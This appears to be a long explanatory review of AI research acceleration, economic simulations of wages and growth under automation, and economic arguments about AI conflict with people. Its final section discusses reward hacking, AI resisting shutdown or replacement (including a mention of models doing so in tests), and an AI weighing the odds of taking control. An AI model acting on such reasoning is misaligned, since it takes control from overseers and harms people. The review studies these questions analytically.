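Another method also gives a low figure. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra point of capability has the same effect as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If laboratories spent a tenth of their research budgets on running AI researchers, a one-point gain would raise total effort by 1.5–3%. For a 15% rise, they would have to spend at least half. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it may not stay small for long.

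On average since early 2025, the loop has probably been too weak to sustain itself. That average is a poor guide to the newest models, because the gain from each point appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. The 15% figure is also based on the assumption that the supply of computing power is fixed. In practice, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so progress could accelerate even below the threshold.

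### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research speeds itself up, economic growth might not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and so feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output but are not part of that feedback loop.

Narrow capabilities may improve faster because a computer can check the work. An AI system that rewrites a training program can run it, measure the speed and try again, thousands of times if necessary. Much of mathematics and programming works the same way, but nobody can check a business strategy or a new drug so quickly. As long as each improvement in algorithms adds as much to broad capabilities as the last one, narrow and broad capabilities accelerate together. If it adds less and less, AI could improve rapidly at software and mathematics while GDP barely changes,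 because weak links would still limit output. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

The same thing can happen within AI research. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double, so progress would speed up and then stall.

METR found signs of this when it set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

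Epoch has tested broader abilities by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grading them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on this work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

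The tasks come from one small organisation, and a model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee time. But the results show that the index doesn't capture something that matters at work. They also cast some doubt on the calibration, which uses the index to predict research productivity. AI research includes planning studies and recognising their main findings, so weakness at these tasks could slow the research loop as well as the wider economy.

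Even among tasks that computers can check, an overall score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by type of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it on software engineering, which is probably closer to the daily work of AI research.

### Whether experiments need more computing power

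By one estimate, 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models, and the rest went into experiments. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could run AI equivalent to millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. Each AI researcher would have roughly a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as a human researcher has now, even before subtracting the chips needed to run the AI.

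How much this matters depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how laboratories responded when computing became cheaper relative to researchers. If computing and researchers can easily replace each other, a laboratory should shift its spending towards whichever gets cheaper. Their estimates range from easy substitution to almost none.

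Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues conclude that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a very large model. But they can already predict some results from very small tests, and a large AI workforce might get better at this.

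Past data are unlikely to settle the question, because laboratories increased staff and computing power together. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*), and Cunningham and colleagues suggest some. A laboratory could give teams random amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive, or vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, computing power is the bottleneck.

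Computing power for the final training of models could be a separate limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some advances work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability and T is training computing power. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A any further achieves nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. They also offer a reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because computing power was growing and those were the algorithms worth finding. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do.

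### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how the company allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) put its best-known figure in the headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

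| What was measured | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Research work AI does with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Approved code that AI wrote | Under 5% or so in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often AI chose better than people in research decisions | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff output with AI | About 4 times | Anthropic staff, estimating their own |
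| Technical workers' output with AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers METR surveyed, estimating their own |
| Share of research computing used for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

Every trend in the table is upward, but none of the figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic calculated the 26% from a list of 378 kinds of research task, weighting each by the staff time it takes and rating how far AI had taken it over. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, output would rise by only 35%. Staff also use AI for the remaining tasks, so a fourfold gain is still possible, but the 26% is weak evidence for it. Tadepalli could not use the ratings to measure capability growth because Anthropic published only the totals.

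Code output is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day since 2024, which is a different baseline. Under either baseline, AI may write longer programs than people would, and some of the extra code may support experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

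Outside checks have been limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor these measurements.

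## Simulated economies: output, wages and living standards

Economists use simulations to estimate how much people would earn if AI research sped up. Measurements inside AI laboratories can show whether the research is speeding up, but not the effect on earnings. To build a simulation, economists write equations for a whole economy, choose values that reproduce known facts such as today's unemployment rate (called calibration), and calculate what happens as machines take over more work. Growth theory shows that automation can raise or lower wages. A calibrated simulation also estimates the size and timing of the change, for one set of assumptions at a time.

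The results are only as reliable as those assumptions. A model can match the economy of 2026 perfectly and still be wrong about 2030, because nobody has data from an economy in which machines do most office work.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the US economy up to 2030. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is part of the company that makes Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Some of the simulation's inputs come from data on how people use Claude.

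The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. In the middle one of its three scenarios, the calculation for 2030 runs as follows:

1. AI can affect 30% of the work people do. All of it is in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers.
2. People use AI for 40% of that work, so AI takes part in 12% of all the work people do.
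3. AI raises productivity by 57% wherever people use it.
4. Three quarters of AI use replaces a worker and the rest assists one. For every four tasks that AI takes over, one new task for people appears.
5. Firms need more computers and other capital. Each 1% rise in the rental price of capital brings in 3% more of it.
6. Displaced workers look for new jobs, often in occupations where they have no experience. Pay in cognitive occupations adjusts slowly, so some people lose their jobs instead of taking a pay cut.

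The first three steps raise overall productivity by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3%, where 0.6 is the labour share and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57. Acemoglu does the same calculation with smaller inputs. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI takes part in | 4% | 12% | 30% |
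| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

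The changes in GDP and wages are relative to the same economy without AI, which grows 2% a year. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The 15% growth in the extreme scenario comes from a rapid increase in the amount of work AI does. If AI stopped spreading and improving in 2030, growth would eventually return to slightly above 2%.

The 9.7% rise in the average wage also overstates workers' gains, because the average excludes people without jobs. With unemployment at 12% instead of 4%, total pay is just 0.5% higher than without AI. Nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

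Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the main version of the extreme scenario, 18% of them are unemployed. If their wages adjusted at once, 2.6% would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If their wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed.

### What the scenarios leave out

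Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, recessions, financial crises and rapid advances in robotics. The 34% rise in other workers' wages therefore depends on machines remaining unable to do their jobs. Capable robots would compete with the electricians and care workers whose pay rises most in the extreme scenario.

Automated research has little effect in the model. Research spending rises only in line with GDP, and the resulting ideas do not improve AI, so the model cannot produce a singularity. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-authored the simulation in which a singularity arrives within six years of software research being fully automated.

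Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, lists criticisms from economists who read an early draft. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Several asked for clearer warnings that the model leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres.

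To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs in new occupations. Of those surveyed, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business by itself by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

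Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Nobody in the survey gave a GDP forecast, so this figure is not a public forecast of GDP. It covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions.

According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in October that U.S. GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", though he called the prospect outlandish. The figure matches the $44.4 trillion that Anthropic gives for the extreme scenario, compared with $34.1 trillion for the modest one. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model doesn't simulate self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI becomes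 much more productive and spreads quickly, so the $44 trillion figure is not evidence that a singularity is likely.

### GATE and the case for faster growth

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, AI progress depends on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power makes it possible to automate more kinds of tasks and run more digital workers, whose output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time.

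Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in this model can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year once AI does 50–70% of tasks. These results allow for weak links by using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6.

The default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tried less favourable assumptions, in which workers could not move to other tasks, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and the planner undervalued research. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI did 40% of tasks.

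The planner spends far more on AI than real investors do. In the default simulation, it spends $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, since full automation could take over work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year. It seems more likely that the model leaves out important obstacles. For example, Epoch AI acknowledges that AI in the model can replace any worker without needing a robot body.

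Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch, calls some of its cost assumptions controversial but values the model as "a starting point to argue about". The model's results support the view that fast automation can overcome weak links. They show little about living standards because the model does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates.

### Why wages can rise while the labour share falls

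The average wage rises despite a falling labour share if output per worker grows fast enough. Whether it does depends largely on how easily firms can get more capital. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the relationship for small changes is

0.6 × (rise in wages) + 0.4 × (rise in the rental price of capital) ≈ rise in productivity.

If firms could rent as many machines as they wanted at the old price, competition would pass the whole productivity gain on to workers. Owners would earn the same return on each machine but own more machines, so their share of income would still rise. In the substantial scenario, the 3% productivity gain would raise wages by more than 5% if the rental price of capital stayed the same. Because that price rises by nearly 5%, wages rise by only 2%. Wages would fall if the rental price rose by more than about 8%.

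The effect is larger in the extreme scenario.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3% (main version) | +32% | +10% | 45% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | 47% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% |

Korinek and colleagues derive a long-run value of 6 from *Uneven Growth* (2021), in which Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that new technology raises inequality by increasing the incomes of capital owners as well as those of skilled workers. Korinek and colleagues halve this value to 3 for the short period up to 2030. Five years of saving at historical rates would not support even the lower value, but they argue that firms can finance computing equipment worldwide and build it within a year or two. This may be less true of the power stations that the equipment needs. Nobody has measured this value, and the rise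 in the average wage depends on it.

Workers do worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. A firm that replaces a $50,000 worker with a $49,000 machine saves $1,000 but stops paying $50,000 in wages. Korinek and colleagues test a less extreme version of this problem. They keep the AI from the substantial scenario but assume that it mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them, and competes for scarce capital. GDP rises by 7%, but keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would be without AI would require transfers equal to 84% of the gain.

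### When automation outruns investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) considers what happens as machines become able to do every task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do everything people can. In the model, tasks range from simple to complex, and machines learn to do the simple ones first. A machine that can do a task does it exactly as well as a worker.

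Workers earn more than machines only while labour is scarce. If machines can do 80% of tasks, labour is scarce only when there are more than four units of capital per unit of labour. With less capital, firms also use people for tasks that machines can do, and workers earn no more than the machines. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. If nobody invested, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks.

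Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Suppose that each year machines take over a fixed percentage of the tasks people still do, and that some tasks always remain for people. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow by about 2% a year if machines take over 1% of those tasks a year, and they grow faster as the automation rate rises to 9%. Beyond that, investment cannot keep up and wages grow more slowly, and above 18% they collapse.

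At an automation rate of 12%, wages grow by 12% a year while output grows by 18%, so the labour share approaches zero even though workers keep getting richer. The paper says the share approaches one, but its formulas imply zero.

| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Full automation after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
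| Full automation after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After full automation, the wage equals what one unit of capital earns. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, this is about 64% below the starting wage. The wage stays there no matter how many machines people build, unless technology improves.

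The 18% growth rate also depends on how much people save. Korinek and Suh's economy becomes an AK model in which a unit of capital produces half its own value each year. People choose how much to save, which gives

growth = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%.

Here 0.10 is the rate at which capital wears out, 0.04 is the rate at which people discount future consumption, and 2 is their risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. To grow this fast, the economy has to save 56% of its output. If it saved 25%, it would grow by only 2.5% under full automation, and wages would still collapse.

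### When land or energy is scarce

Unlike slow investment, a shortage of land or minerals may be permanent. Korinek and Suh repeat the scenario with 1% automation a year, but assume that a resource in fixed supply accounts for a tenth of income. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. Eventually people stop adding to the capital stock, and growth ends.

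This outcome is bleaker than Trammell and Korinek's land example, in which output keeps growing while wages fall, because Korinek and Suh assume that technology does not improve. When they let machines also do research, the returns to every input rise, including wages. Whether wages fall for good therefore depends on whether technical progress can make up for the scarce resource and raise the productivity of people as well as machines.

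*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares this with earlier economies. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input and population growth kept most people poor. Afterwards, labour became scarce, and wages in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. Full automation would end the scarcity of labour.

### Who owns the machines

People could still live well if wages were low, as long as they had another source of income. Suppose machines suddenly became able to do all the work in Korinek and Suh's starting economy. Bringing workers' incomes back up to their old wage would take about a third of output at first, but only about 6% after ten years of 18% growth.

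However, the tax could slow that growth. Under Korinek and Suh's saving rule, a permanent one-third tax on all income from machines would cut growth from 18% to about 10% a year. Even at 10%, output would double in about seven years, so the economy could afford generous transfers. Without them, people who owned no capital would be much poorer, even though the economy was growing faster than any in history.

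The same applies on a smaller scale before full automation. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income at what it would be without AI and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The US spends roughly the same share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for older people. Korinek and colleagues warn that transfers this large in response to technological change have no precedent. Most people who lost work to Chinese imports received no compensation.

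Governments could pay everyone a basic income or give everyone a share of the capital. In *Transformative AI*, a speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) mentions both options and says that the problem is worst between countries. A government can tax machines within its borders, but people in a country with few machines would depend on the generosity of others.

Another option is to steer technology towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. The speech summarises work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that steering is a useful addition when redistribution is costly, but becomes less effective as labour matters less. It would therefore help most before full automation. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can benefit workers, but the economy gives up a growing share of output. Reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could also keep wages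 rising if there were enough such jobs.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) is more pessimistic about inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because more capital made labour more valuable, which limited this concentration. That limit disappears if machines can replace workers.

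Small differences in saving or investment returns would then matter more. If two families start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 6% a year and the other's by 4%, the first will be nearly seven times as rich after a century. At present, wages give people without inherited wealth a way to catch up. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell says that poorer countries might also stop catching up with richer ones. As a remedy, Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich.

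Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies by separating questions that the essay combines, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately bears a tax. This is useful because a labour share near zero does not by itself imply growing inequality. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines and saved the same fraction of their income, inequality would not grow. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find that owners take all of national income only under certain conditions, in which case Bond and Kremens favour a tax-funded basic income.

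Other critics question Trammell and Patel's scenario. thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that are false or even absurd. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that AI could do everything while property law stayed the same. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that he considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world in which a few people own everything. Thompson also points out that people found new kinds of work when farming needed fewer workers.

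The farming example is weak evidence about full automation, because tractors could not do the new jobs. The point about property is stronger, because shares in a machine economy have value only if courts, governments and the machines themselves keep respecting the owners' claims. Even an equal division of shares would not protect people if AI systems took control of the capital.

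## Economic arguments on whether advanced AI would work against people

Whether AI systems would respect people's property and other interests is partly an economic question. Economists have long studied similar problems, such as employees who pursue their own aims and countries that cannot trust each other. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who called the ideas behind losing control of AI "profoundly economic" but noted that economists had paid them little attention. Economic arguments have since appeared both for expecting conflict and for expecting peace.

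### Goals that leave something out

Anyone who hires help faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. The principal wants a job done, but the agent who does it has other aims too. A complete contract would solve the problem by setting the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, the agreement probably doesn't cover a hurricane or rotten peas.

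Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that people who give an AI a goal face the same difficulty as people who write contracts. Developers often train AI with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, but no rule covers everything they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps largely unavoidable because designers cannot foresee every situation or measure everything they want.

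Rewarding only what is easy to measure can worsen overall performance. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, if designers can only roughly reward a self-driving car for being considerate to other drivers, they might do better to weaken its reward for speed.

People cope with incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill the gaps. A worker paid only for carrying boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI needs some way to draw on rules from outside its stated goal. Since 2018, language models have partly met this need, because they learn from human writing, which shows that people dislike broken vases. But the worker also has a reason to care, since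 she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job.

Conflicting goals alone need not harm the principal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) cites a standard result that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly. This result would not apply to an AI that understands its work better than its overseers do. It also assumes that someone can enforce the contract.

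### How bad an incomplete goal can get

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose goal includes only some of the things people value. The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Resources are scarce, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the robot's goal, because the other two are harder to measure.

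Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 3, while diversity and well-being both start at 6. The robot might then take the following path.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

People gain at first, so early results would suggest that the goal was a good one. Later they lose more than they gained, while the robot's score keeps rising.

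Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited. Under two conditions, a robot that keeps pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push people below any given level of value. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, if extra revenue becomes worth less and less. Second, something the goal omits must be able to get bad enough to bring people below that level, and each further sacrifice of it must free more resources for the robot. The example fails the second condition because negative numbers also have positive squares, so sacrifices below zero free no more resources. The loss therefore stops at about a fifth of the starting value. This shows that a forgotten detail need not be catastrophic. The theorem is more worrying for things that can get extremely bad, such as the climate or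 human health, and for AI powerful enough to push them that far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange for things the designers never thought of. The second is for the designers to keep updating the goal so that it always covers what people currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal.

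### Resources as a means to almost any end

Naudé summarises the argument, developed by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a capable AI might not let people change its goal. Some aims, called instrumental goals, are useful for almost any final goal. An AI built to cure diseases would have the same reasons as the imaginary paperclip maker to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

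Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, infers that almost any transformative AI would seek power and become impossible to switch off or reprogram. If so, developers could not learn by trial and error, so the first such AI would need the right goals. Growiec adds that laboratories may race ahead even if they expect the AI to be unfriendly, because each fears a rival will win and decide the future. On this view, human extinction is the default outcome of unrestricted development. Growiec and the economist Klaus Prettner have since built growth scenarios that include extinction.

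Seeking power also has drawbacks, which the phrase "almost any" leaves out. Suppose an AI could achieve 70% of its goal by cooperating, 100% by taking control, and nothing if it tried to take control and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 70%. If cooperation would achieve only 20% of its goal, a chance just over 20% is enough. If it expects people to shut it down whatever it does, it loses nothing by trying, so even a tiny chance of success is enough. An AI therefore has the most reason for conflict if it has a good chance of winning, wants far more than people will give it, or expects no future under human control.

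### Would a power-seeking AI hold back?

Gans argues that a power-seeking AI would face a control problem of its own. In his version of the paperclip story, the AI can take over the world's resources only by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. But it can control this specialist no better than people can control the paperclip maker. The specialist might keep the resources and make no paperclips, so a far-sighted paperclip maker would never switch it on.

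The argument holds only while the control problem remains unsolved. An AI that learned to pass on its goals could build a successor safely, perhaps before people learned to do the same. It might not need a successor, because it could run millions of copies of itself with the same goal. And like the laboratories in Growiec's race, it might risk building a successor it couldn't control if it expected to lose everything by waiting.

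Naudé argued on different grounds that AI built on expected utility theory raised safety problems but no real alignment problem. Economists and AI researchers both use this theory to model decision-makers, who weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to develop the theory, thought it suited only "small worlds", where a decision-maker can consider every possible outcome before acting. In a large world, some outcomes cannot be considered until they arise. In Naudé's view, AI built on the theory was confined to small worlds such as search engines and chatbots.

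That judgement was about the narrow AI of 2022. General-purpose models now write software, find security flaws and carry out plans in many fields, and Naudé accepted that alignment would become a real problem if AI became general. Even in 2022 the conclusion did not quite follow, because an AI that copes badly with large worlds can still do harm in them if it acts confidently on a list of outcomes that omits the important one.

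### Trade, law and rights for AI

Robin Hanson, whose model of machine intelligence predicted growth of 45% a year, has long argued that shared laws matter more than shared values. Most people deal peacefully with strangers whose values they do not share, because they gain from trade and courts punish theft. Young workers could overpower retired people and take their savings, but the laws that stop them also protect the workers' own property. Machines that relied on contracts and property among themselves would likewise have a reason to leave human property alone.

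This would protect people only if robbing them put the machines' own property at risk. Societies have often been able to deny one group the protections they gave others. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law gives AI no reason to remain peaceful. Companies own the AI systems they build. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would side with the company. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, as some current models have done in tests, and people who foresee resistance have reason to act first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would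 prefer peace to conflict.

Threats would not help, because the AI already expects to lose everything. A simple promise not to switch it off would not help either, because keeping the promise would cost people money and the AI would expect them to break it sooner or later.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They use a sale to illustrate the effect. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell of this table.

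| What happens | Without enforceable contracts | With enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Buyer takes the goods without paying | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Seller takes the money without delivering | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither pays nor delivers | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without contracts, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so no sale takes place and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, both sides do better by keeping the bargain. An AI could make the same kind of bargain, providing a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A court could enforce many such deals because each is small, but it could not enforce a pact against war, because a successful attack would leave no one to bring a suit. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property, much as the worker avoids the vase because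 she might have to pay for it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the long-run gains from trade between people and AI would soon exceed anything either side could seize today. But an AI that won a conflict with people would keep producing, using everyone's resources, and would lose only the extra output that people could add to what machines could make alone. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of very roughly human ability, and accept that a far stronger system might need nothing from people.

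### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might have something to sell even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The machine could write 10 reports in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could write only one. If the machine's owner trades five reports for a repair, the person gets five times as many reports as they could have written in that time, and the owner ends up with five more than if the machine had made the repair. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein think it could keep trade worthwhile for much longer than many people expect.

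The example leaves out the cost of keeping a person alive. Suppose a person produces 1 unit of output a day, but machines could produce 2 units with the land and energy needed to keep that person alive. No employer will pay a wage above 1, while machine owners will pay up to 2 for the land and energy. The person is still better off working than not working, as the theory predicts, but the wage buys only half of what they need to survive.

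A person who owns half of the resources they need can buy the other half with their wage. If better tools raised the person's output to 3, the wage could cover the full cost of living, at least until machines improved further.

However, with the same numbers, a ruthless AI would have a motive for theft. It could get 2 units by using the person's resources itself, but only 1 by leaving them to the person and taking everything that person produced. Comparative advantage explains why parties who cannot rob each other gain from trade, but it does not show that trade is more profitable than robbery.

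### Bargaining with a growing power

Taking resources by force can destroy some of them if the owners fight back. Suppose people and an AI both want control of resources worth 100. A fight would destroy 20 of that, and the AI would have a 60% chance of winning the rest. On average, the AI would get 48 from fighting and people would get 32. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gave each side more than that, which is possible because avoiding the fight saves 20. Conflicting goals and unequal power are therefore not enough to make war rational.

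One or both sides might misjudge their chances. If people thought the AI had only a 30% chance of winning, they would expect 56 from a fight and demand at least that much. The AI would still demand at least 48, so the two demands would total at least 104, with only 100 to share. Such mistakes seem quite likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and either side might gain by misrepresenting its strength.

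War can be rational even without mistakes if the balance of power is changing. Suppose both sides know that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%. The AI could then expect 72 from a fight and would accept no less, leaving people with at most 28. If people fight now, they can expect 32. Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 60 for the AI and 40 for people to fighting now, but people could not rely on the AI to honour it once the AI could expect 72 from a fight.

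Salib and Goldstein, citing the political scientist James Fearon, describe this as a reason for a declining power to attack a rising one, and give the First World War as an arguable example. In their view, trade avoids the problem because it makes both sides richer. But in this example, if the sides later shared the gains from peace equally, trade would have to raise the total from 100 to 128 for people to receive 32. It might not do that if human work added little to what machines could do.

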